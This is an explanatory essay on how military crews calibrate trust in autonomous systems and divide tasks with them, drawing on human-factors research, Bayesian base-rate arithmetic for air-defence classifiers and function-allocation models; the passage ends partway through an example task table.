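# Trust and the division of tasks between military crews and autonomous machines

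## Crews, autonomous machines and the meaning of trust

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that share tasks and depend on each other to finish a mission. Armed forces are forming such teams in aircraft, ground units and command posts, where software may fly a jet, drive a vehicle, sort radar tracks or recommend a target while people do the rest. The people have to decide, often in seconds, whether to leave the machine in charge. Engineering psychologists have studied that decision for decades, usually as a question of trust.

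In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied nine pilots in real aircraft. In nine combat scenarios, an autonomous agent (software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) controlled the pilot's own jet in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot monitored the agent and worked on a separate mission-management task. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, envisions the same division of work for future fighters, with pilots managing the larger battle while an agent does the dogfighting. Its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that such agents flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 with a safety pilot aboard.

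The pilot in a crew like this can trust the agent too much or too little. If she assumes that it will always avoid the ground, she may be reading sensor data when it points the jet at the ground and look up too late. If she trusts it too little, she may keep checking it even when it is flying well, fall behind on the sensor data, miss a second enemy aircraft, and finally take the stick in the middle of a manoeuvre that was working.

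People trusted automation too much or too little long before fighter software existed. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Highland and colleagues could measure how often their pilots checked the agent or switched it off, but they left to future work the question of whether a given pilot trusted it too much, too little or about right, which requires measuring the machine as well as the pilot.

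### Automation, autonomy and control

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes an autopilot that holds a heading, and also a filter that picks which radar tracks a crew will see, even though the filter doesn't physically move anything.

How much of the job stays with the crew is a separate matter. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with air-defence systems, describes a continuum. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does part of the work but people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, also called on-the-loop control, the machine runs everything automatically while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when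 necessary. An air-defence battery shows the difference: with an operator in the loop it will not fire until the operator authorises the shot, and with an operator on the loop it will fire unless the operator stops it. (Researchers have cut this continuum into much finer levels of automation.)

Hawley puts autonomy at the far end of his continuum, and means by it that people can neither guide the machine nor intervene. Other researchers define autonomy by what the machine can do. For Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an autonomous machine makes its own decisions, has some authority to direct its own actions, and can respond to situations that its designers did not plan for. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, similarly distinguishes rule-based automation, which pursues outcomes that a programmer fixed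 in advance, from autonomous systems, which learn and are therefore not directly predictable. The dogfighting agent picks its own manoeuvres, but its pilot can switch it off, so it is autonomous for Lyons and under supervisory control for Hawley. The word has Lyons's sense in "human-autonomy team", where the people are mostly supervisors.

Unpredictability changes the supervisor's job. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight in which autonomy software of this type controlled the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed US combat aircraft. The agent only had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot would do by following known rules. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search, the test pilot supervising it, commanded a pre-planned heading. Pilots are trained to read any surprise from a machine as a malfunction. That reflex was right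 this time, but Search argues that it will often be wrong with agents, because people buy them to find solutions that the operator did not think of.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. A pilot who could verify the agent's every move in advance, or who had nothing to lose, would not need to trust it.

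Because trust is an attitude, it is distinct from reliance, which is what a person does with the machine: leaving it in charge, or acting on its output. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, its actual capability to do the job at hand. Each can occur without the others:

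- A pilot may trust an automated mode and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. That is trust without reliance.
- A missile-defence crew may doubt its automatic mode and use it anyway, because, as Hawley explains, a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complex for people to run step by step. That is reliance without trust.
- A controller in a paper mill may do its job well while the operators refuse to touch it. The machine is trustworthy, and nobody trusts or relies on it.
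- The crew of the Royal Majesty trusted and relied on a navigation system that had stopped deserving it.

People's stated trust in a machine can be a poor guide to their behaviour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had seventeen active-duty military aviators work on a simulated multitasking test with automation available. The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict their use of the automation. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result is a good reason not to use questionnaire scores as a substitute for observing behaviour. The experiment also distinguished reliance through delegation, in which a person hands over a task unprompted, from reliance through compliance, in which the person follows the machine's prompt.

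Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's ability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; a crew with poor resolution trusts an excellent machine about as much as a mediocre one. Specificity is whether the crew trusts the right part of the machine at the right moment. A pilot might reasonably trust an agent to manoeuvre against one opponent but not three, or in clear air but not close to the ground. If she had a single overall level of trust in the agent, it could be right on average but still too high or too low in a critical situation.

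A pilot can draw on three kinds of information about an autonomous agent, which Lee and See call the bases of trust. Performance is what the machine does, including its record, its reliability and its ability at the current task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the crew is using it as they intended. If an agent has won forty practice dogfights, that record is performance information. If the pilot also knows that the agent learned only against single opponents in simulation, she has process information, and she can see how little she can infer from those wins about a fight against three. If she has the purpose information that its designers never meant it for low-level flight, she knows to take over before the jet descends, without first having to see the agent fail.

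People also infer one basis from another, guessing at the process from the performance or at the performance from the purpose. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and is fragile when it rests on one. Some of the evidence comes from research on trust between people, including those in close relationships, so the claim is plausible for machines but not established. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the three bases to an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, to track how trust forms and fades during autonomous flight.

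In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, often because of false alarms. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. For example, a warning system might catch 99 in 100 real missile launches and sound wrongly in only 1 in 100 harmless cases. If one case in a thousand is a real launch, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. A crew that learns from these false alarms to ignore the system will also ignore its warning of a real launch.

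Their fourth term, abuse, concerns the people who design and buy the machine rather than the operator. It means automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. A pilot, for example, may be left only to watch a machine that almost never fails. If she stops watching, an investigator could record her lapse as misuse, but Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse.

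### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Most later experiments on displays and handovers use these levels. The pilot in the dogfight perceives a second aircraft on her sensor display, understands that it is hostile and turning towards her, and projects that it will be in firing position within half a minute. She can fail at any level, but a supervisor is particularly likely to fail at the second and third, because the machine's next move depends on reasoning that she did not do and may not be able to see.

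Workload is the mental demand that a set of tasks places on a person. Automation may not lower it, because supervising machines is itself a task. Bhaskara notes that an operator in charge of several uncrewed aircraft must monitor each one, replan and assign new tasks as the mission changes, and that this load can reduce the operator's situation awareness or lead to overreliance on the machines. In tests by Ranes and colleagues, aviators scored better the longer they left automation engaged, but they did not report lower workload. Low workload isn't a sign of safety either, since an operator who has stopped paying attention may feel very little strain. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) therefore measured workload together with gaze, trust and task performance when they studied how pilots divide their attention between an agent and their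 other duties.

### Tool or teammate

Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot with a drone wingman. A pilot routinely sets an autopilot's heading and altitude and trusts it with his life, but he would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of his human wingman. He can check what the autopilot does, whereas a wingman has to choose its own actions and he has to believe that it will support him. Lyons and colleagues therefore reserve "teammate" for a machine that can act on its own authority, communicates, makes its intentions clear, shares with the person an understanding of the task and of who does what, and relies on the person, who relies on it in turn. They class a machine that lacks these qualities as a tool. The review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* goes further and counts social bonding as part of teaming.

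*What, why and when*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treats the notion of a "team" as the doubtful part of human-machine teaming. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) raised the dispute with fellow human-factors researchers, citing the objection that machines have limited self-awareness and lack robust mental models of the world. In the replies, Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University raised a more practical worry, that people readily credit objects with minds. Giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can raise both trust in the car and impressions of its competence. This does not improve the car's driving, and a crew that hears "teammate" may likewise expect judgement that the machine does not have, such as noticing that an order no longer makes sense.

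Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University answered that a teammate need not resemble a human, and that machines may be best thought of as members of another species. People already work this way with search-and-rescue dogs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) bases its scheme on the military dog handler, proposing that a person stay with one AI system and help repair it to learn why it goes wrong. The paper insists that AI systems are teammates rather than tools, but concedes that machines probably have nothing like a dog's sincere attachment. The word "tool" can also mislead. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University pointed out that a machine that processes data and offers a conclusion changes how its user thinks, and that a designer who pictures a hammer will overlook this.

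Much of the disagreement is about whether a crew needs to believe that the machine means well. Lyons and colleagues think that a pilot must attribute benevolence to an autonomous wingman, or he will waste the mission watching and second-guessing it. But second-guessing is wasteful only if the wingman is good at its job, and they also cite Lee and See's point that automation has no intentions, so faith in its goodwill is really faith in its designers. It is safer to keep only the part of the idea that engineers can build and test, which is a machine that announces its next move and keeps to its share of the work. A pilot does not need to think that the machine cares about him for this to work.

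### What is different about military crews

Airline crews and their autopilots face bad weather and worn parts, but seldom an opponent who wants the autopilot to fail. Military crews do face such an opponent, whose decoys and false signals can make a machine's good test record worthless. Search adds that an adversary may delay, cut or corrupt the link between operator and aircraft. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists further strains that civilian robotics rarely has to allow for, including the death of a team leader and the isolation of a soldier from the team. A mistaken shot cannot be taken back, but a late one may get the crew killed, so extra caution is not always safer, and there is often no time for it. Decisive moments are also rare, so crews have little experience from which to judge how far to trust the machine. Hawley recalls that after the US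 Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

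## Working out when a crew should rely on the machine

A crew can match its trust to what a machine can do only if somebody has worked that out, partly by arithmetic. For example, an air-defence battery may use a classifier, which is software that labels each radar track "missile" or "not a missile". The crew needs to know how often a "missile" label is right, how sure it should be before it fires, and whether its own second opinion will make the classification better or worse. Each answer is a one-line calculation, but the crew often doesn't know the inputs.

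### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. An operator who expects the classifier to be right nine times in ten is on the line if it is right that often.

A numerical example also shows the effect of poor resolution. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time in one mode and 60% in another, and an operator expects 80% from the better mode and 75% from the worse. The average of her expectations is exactly right, but her trust differs by only 5 points between modes whose accuracy differs by 35, so she will double-check the better mode too often and the worse one too seldom.

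Lee and See divide the specificity of trust into functional and temporal. An operator's trust has functional specificity if she trusts a radar to follow a track but not to identify it, and temporal specificity if she trusts the classifier less while the enemy is jamming the radar. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a case where trust must also depend on the individual output. A device that distinguishes friendly soldiers from enemies may return "friendly" or "unknown", and a soldier should not rely on the two replies equally, because a person labelled "unknown" could be on either side.

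*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) measures miscalibration by subtracting capability from trust. In its computer model, which had no human participants, simulated teams with an unreliable robot reached a trust score of 73.2 while succeeding at 33.4% of their tasks. The teams clearly trusted the robot too much, but a trust score and a success rate are in different units, so the 40-point difference doesn't mean much. Trust is easier to check when it is expressed as a probability. If an operator thinks that a "missile" label is right 90% of the time, someone can test that by counting how often the label is correct.

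### The same classifier in different skies

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 99% of missiles and mislabels 2% of all other tracks as missiles. If missiles are rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with the launch warnings described earlier. For example, if 100 of 10,000 tracks are missiles, the classifier correctly labels 99 of them. The other 9,900 tracks are aircraft, birds and clutter, and it mislabels 198 of those as missiles. The crew sees 297 "missile" labels, and only 99 of them, or one in three, are right.

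Bayes' rule gives the same result for any sky. If b is the base rate, the share of tracks that really are missiles, then

probability that a "missile" label is right = 0.99b / (0.99b + 0.02(1 − b))

| Share of tracks that are missiles | "Missile" label is right | "Not a missile" label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | about 1 time in 98,000 |
| 1% | 33% | about 1 time in 9,700 |
| 10% | 85% | about 1 time in 880 |
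| 50% | 98% | about 1 time in 99 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In a quiet sky, the crew can rely heavily on "not a missile" and should treat "missile" as a reason to look harder. In a mass raid, the "missile" label is nearly always right, but about one in a hundred objects labeled "not a missile" is a real missile.

Real base rates can be lower than any in the table. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine missile engagements by Patriot batteries and some 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. If each sortie were one track, little more than 1% of the "missile" labels from the classifier in this example would be correct. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed the same problem even in very sensitive detectors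 with very strict thresholds.

A confidence figure on a display has the same weakness. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another. If engineers tuned the classifier on exercise data in which half the tracks were missiles, a displayed confidence of 98% should drop to about 33% in a sky where missiles make up 1% of tracks, but the crew will still see 98% unless someone applies the correction.

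### How sure is sure enough to fire

Whether to shoot depends on both the probability that the track is a missile and the loss each mistake would cause. Let p be that probability, C_false the loss from engaging something harmless, and C_miss the loss from letting a missile through. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

- If the crew fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
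- If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.

Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful engagement is four times as bad as a miss, the crew should fire only when the probability that a track is a missile exceeds 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. When missiles make up 1% of tracks, a track labeled "missile" has a 0.33 probability of being one, so the crew should hold fire and look for other evidence. When they make up half of tracks, the probability is 0.98, and the crew should fire. The label alone justifies firing only when missiles make up more than about 7.5% of tracks.

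Elkan points out that it can be rational to act as if something were true when it probably isn't, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a battery is defending a city against chemical warheads and a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold for firing falls to 1/11, about 0.09. The crew should then fire on a label that is wrong two times in three, and an investigator who looks only at the outcome will usually find that the crew shot at something harmless.

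Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, an error he finds in a published dataset on bank loans. An analyst could make the same error for a battery by counting an interceptor as a cost of a wrongful engagement but not of a correct shot, which also uses one up. Counting it in both cases changes the formula to C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_hit), where C_hit is the cost of a correct shot. If using up an interceptor is a tenth as costly as a miss, the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.82, and it rises further when interceptors are running out.

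### When to overrule the machine

Many crews don't make the choice themselves but review one that a machine has made. Suppose that the machine picks between two options and is right 90% of the time. The crew rejects a share d of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. Since there are only two options, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right answer, and

team accuracy = 0.9(1 − f) + 0.1d = 0.9 + 0.1d − 0.9f

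When the machine is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the crew rejects wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which it rejects right ones. A crew that catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct outputs raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If it wrongly overrules 10%, accuracy falls to 86%, which is worse than the machine alone. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99 to 1.

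This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, though, and they may not be. Suppose the crew is reviewing recommendations to fire, which are right nine times in ten, and a wrongful engagement is again four times as bad as a miss. The review then helps if 0.1 × 4 × d exceeds 0.9 × f, so the crew needs to be only 2.25 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who would be useless on a routine sorting job can therefore be well worth having when the decision is whether to fire.

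We can learn almost nothing about whether a crew is right to overrule the machine from how often it does so. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. At that same rate of agreement, the team is right every time if all the outputs people reject are wrong, but only 33.3% of the time if all the outputs they reject are right.

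Yet researchers often use agreement as their measure. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that studies treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. This is a strong objection, because a crew that accepts everything from a 90% accurate machine will score 100% on agreement and 90% on accuracy without exercising any judgement. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same point about people who always follow an accurate system.

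The remedy is to score responses to right and wrong outputs separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends. In one of its experiments, people who read explanations written by a language model agreed readily with correct predictions but recovered least often from incorrect ones. People who saw a plain probability recovered most often. The differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that explanations do harm, but an agreement score would not have revealed that possibility.

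*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also records the person's answer before they see the machine's advice. This separates people who over-rely on the machine, by dropping a correct answer for bad advice, from people who were already wrong and had the machine confirm their answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets out a stricter standard that also requires knowing the person's own answer. It compares the team's performance with the best that could be achieved by combining the person's information with the machine's. A crew in combat has no time to write down a first answer, so these methods belong in simulators and exercises.

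### Alarms and silence

An alarm is silent most of the time, and a crew has to decide how to respond to its silence as well as its sound. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is taking no precautions while it is silent.

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm's sound less informative. Misses should reduce reliance and send people back to checking the instruments themselves, since the alarm's silence then tells them less. If an alarm never misses, its user can ignore the instruments until it sounds, however many false alarms it gives.

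Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The rest had one of two faulty alarms, each right on 60% of trials. One sounded for all 40 failures but also 32 times when nothing was wrong. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

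Students whose alarm missed some failures behaved much as the theory predicts. When it did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but their tracking suffered because they kept checking the gauge. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. They also tracked worse than students with the perfect alarm when their own alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Overall, they detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm.

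Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people conclude that the whole device is bad instead of working out which part is. That would be a failure of functional specificity. The students were not aircrew and the alarm was unusually poor, but pilots flying simulated drones had shown a similar pattern in earlier experiments, though the statistical evidence was weaker. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), eye tracking showed that pilots whose aids were prone to false alarms looked more at the raw gauges and less at their other tasks.

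In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Designers usually choose how readily an alarm sounds, and they may be tempted to set the threshold low so that it misses nothing. On this evidence, a low threshold increases detections but also slows the crew's responses to the alarm and leaves them less attention for everything else.

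### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All of these calculations depend on error rates that somebody has to measure. Suppose the 2% figure for mislabelled tracks comes from a trial in which the classifier got 2 of 100 harmless tracks wrong. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from about 0.2% to 7%. If missiles make up 1% of tracks, the chance that a "missile" label is right could be between about 12% and 80%. A crew with a firing threshold of 0.8 cannot tell from this trial whether that chance is far below the threshold or close to it.

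A second opinion may be worth much less than it seems. If another classifier with the same error rates but independent errors also labels the track a missile, the probability that it is one rises from 33% to 96%. But if both classifiers use the same radar return and the same oddities fool them both, the probability stays at 33%. An operator who checks the classifier against the display it took its data from has much the same problem, so in the override sum her d is lowest on the tracks where the team needs it to be high.

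The enemy controls how many missiles are in the sky and when they arrive. A base rate that averages 1% over a month may be close to zero on most nights and 50% during a ten-minute raid, so the monthly average is wrong nearly all the time. Decoys are a worse problem because Elkan's correction for a new base rate assumes that missiles and harmless tracks each look the same as before, and decoys are harmless tracks made to look like missiles. If 1,000 of the 9,900 harmless tracks are decoys and the classifier mistakes half of them for missiles, a "missile" label is right about 13% of the time instead of 33%, and the crew could not detect the change from its peacetime statistics.

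Benk and Sokol raise a broader objection. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the machine with, a standard that doesn't change, and a fixed list of options, and they argue that researchers have applied it to decisions that have none of these. In their view better mathematics wouldn't fix the problem, because it works only once somebody has settled what the decision is. The objection matters less for identifying radar tracks, since investigators can often establish afterwards what a track was, than for judging how bad each kind of error is. No test firing can show that a wrongful engagement is four times as bad as a miss, and if a commander thinks it is only twice as bad, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.67.

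## Dividing the tasks between crew and machine

Someone has to decide which tasks a machine will do before the crew can decide whether to rely on it. Engineers call this first decision function allocation. The methods below produce a plan before the mission starts, but the crew and machine may still trade tasks in flight.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things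 at once. A designer who follows this list gives each task to whichever does it better.

Software now recognises many patterns better than people do, so several tasks listed in 1951 as better done by people are now better done by machines. A designer can fix that by updating the list. The harder problem is that the list treats each task separately, as if it did not affect the others.

The list gives detection to the machine and judgement about the target to the pilot, but this division works only if the machine sends her enough information to decide in time. Suppose an enemy missile battery switches on its radar for 40 seconds. If the machine sends her the radar's location and a camera picture, she may need 15 seconds to decide. If it sends only the label "hostile radar", she has to find everything else herself, and the radar may be off before she finishes.

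Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963). He argued that people and machines complement each other and should not be compared, because once engineers can describe a task precisely enough to score both on it, they can usually build a machine that does it better. *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2014) defends the list as simple and broadly right. The list is a reasonable way to start dividing tasks, but it leaves out what the crew and the machine have to pass to each other.

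### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, replaced the choice between person and machine with a ten-point scale from one to the other. The table paraphrases a later, shortened version and adds an air-defence battery as an example.

| Level | What the computer does | In an air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
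| 1 | Gives no help | The crew finds, picks and engages targets itself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every track in range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the three most threatening tracks |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends engaging track 12 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It fires when the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It fires in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
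| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It fires and reports the shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It fires and keeps a log that the crew can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It fires and reports only shots that meet its own criteria |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | It fires, and the crew has no part |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes control from in-the-loop to on-the-loop. But a battery may not actually operate at its nominal level. If checking a track takes eight seconds and four tracks start their ten-second countdowns together, the operator can check only one in time, so the battery effectively operates at level 7 for the other three.

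A single scale also can't describe a battery that sorts tracks automatically but leaves firing to the crew. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore split a task into four stages and let the designer automate each to its own degree:

- Gathering information: the battery points its radar and filters out clutter.
- Analysing it: the battery labels a track as a missile and predicts where it will land.
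- Deciding: the battery selects a track to engage.
- Acting: the battery launches and guides the interceptor.

Patriot's two operating modes, for instance, differ mainly at the third stage.

To choose a level of automation for each stage, the designer starts with a candidate level and asks whether it would lower the crew's workload while still letting them understand the situation, keep checking the machine and keep their skills. If it would, the designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and reconsiders the level if either is unacceptable. The result is usually a range of acceptable levels. Parasuraman and colleagues would accept high automation of the first two stages when the machine is reliable. They advise much more caution at the decision stage when mistakes have serious consequences, except where a person could not respond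 in time.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a similar division from experience. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would not let a machine decide to kill in close ground combat.

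In the four-stage model, that means automating much of the analysis and little of the decision. His own case shows that a human decision is no safeguard when every input is wrong in the same way. He would consider letting machines select targets in less cluttered places, such as high altitude or the open ocean. Even the sky can be confusing, though, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

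### What more automation does to the crew

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the model's trade-offs in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more within a stage, and then looked at four outcomes.

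| Outcome | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
| Workload while the machine works | Lower, but the pattern is weaker |
| Situation awareness | Worse |
| Performance when the machine fails | Worse |

The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, plausibly because operators who no longer have to choose can approve the machine's choice without keeping up with the situation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a related difference in a simulated targeting task. When the aid was wrong, people's accuracy suffered more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information.

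Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The meta-analysis is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Degrees of automation are only ranked, so designers cannot use a coefficient to calculate how many seconds one more degree would add to recovery time.

The effect may also be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test for the effect. For a crew that might lose an aircraft, it is safer to assume the effect is real until a test with that crew and machine shows otherwise.

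A recent air force experiment shows how hard such tests are to run. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a preliminary study of a strike mission in a simulated Rafale fighter. Participants had to hit ground targets, refuel in flight and avoid surface-to-air missiles. They flew without help, with an autopilot that they could switch on, or with an AI that offered to take over heading and altitude.

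Average performance was 64% without help, 81% with the autopilot and 89% with the AI. Missed strikes fell from 33% to 12.5% and then to 8%, and workload fell from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 on a 20-point scale. These figures fit the routine benefits in the meta-analysis. But participants always completed the conditions in that order, twice through, and the mission stayed largely the same, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

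### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board reviewed the Pentagon's studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they gave designers little help. The board still supported autonomy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* quotes the board's call to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

The board objected that a level of autonomy describes the machine, while a mission's result depends on the machine and its people together. An aircraft also performs many functions at once, each with a different division of labour, and the right division changes between take-off and attack. The board wanted designers to state who has which function and responsibility in each phase of the mission and at each rank, from pilot to commander.

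The four-stage model partly addresses this, since a designer can fill it in separately for each task and phase, but it doesn't specify what the pilot and the machine need from each other. For example, two aircraft may both be at level 5 even though one sends the pilot a picture with its request to fire and the other sends only the request.

Hepworth and colleagues object to close control because it assumes that the machine has little autonomy and the operator micromanages it. They propose commanding machines much as Western armies say they command soldiers, through mission command. The commander states the purpose, assigns roles, sets limits and monitors progress, and the subordinate works out the method.

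Mission command suits a fast-moving mission or one with a poor radio link. But Hepworth and colleagues reach mixed conclusions about whether machines can satisfy several of its principles. A machine may stay within every written limit and still defeat the purpose of the mission, so the commander has to write those limits more carefully than for a human subordinate.

### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a method for finding what each side needs from the other, and described it in *Coactive Design* (2014). It asks who could do each part of a job and who could help. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

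1. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks, and list the capacities that each requires, such as sensing, knowledge or judgement.
2. Write down the possible arrangements of the team. Each names one member as the performer and the others as supporters.
3. Rate the performer on every capacity. It can do the work alone, do it with less than full reliability, contribute but need help, or not do it at all.
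4. Rate each supporter. Its help may be impossible, necessary, useful for reliability or useful for speed.
5. Look for dependences. If the performer cannot manage alone, the dependence is hard and the design must support it. If help would merely improve the result, the dependence is soft and the designer can decide whether it is worth the cost.
6. For each dependence that the design will support, specify what the partners must be able to observe about each other, what they must be able to predict, and how one can direct the other.
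7. Build the system, see how the changes affect the other dependences, and revise.

The fifth step also reveals tasks that only one member can do, where a single failure would stop the mission. The sixth step turns an allocation into requirements for displays and controls.

Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the approach in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the team won the 2013 simulation round and came second in the 2015 finals. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill. The ratings in steps 3 and 4 are also judgements, so a designer who overrates the machine will produce a table that looks orderly but contains the wrong dependences.

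### A strike against air defences

Suppose a pilot leads two armed, uncrewed aircraft against a mobile surface-to-air missile battery on the edge of a coastal city. Her commander has named the battery as the target, and the enemy will probably jam her radio link to the uncrewed aircraft. The table shows an example of how the tasks could be divided and does not come from any air force's doctrine.

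| Task | Performs | Supports | May veto | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the target, area and time limit | Commander | Planning software compares routes | Higher headquarters | Aircraft keep the stored limits and cannot widen them |
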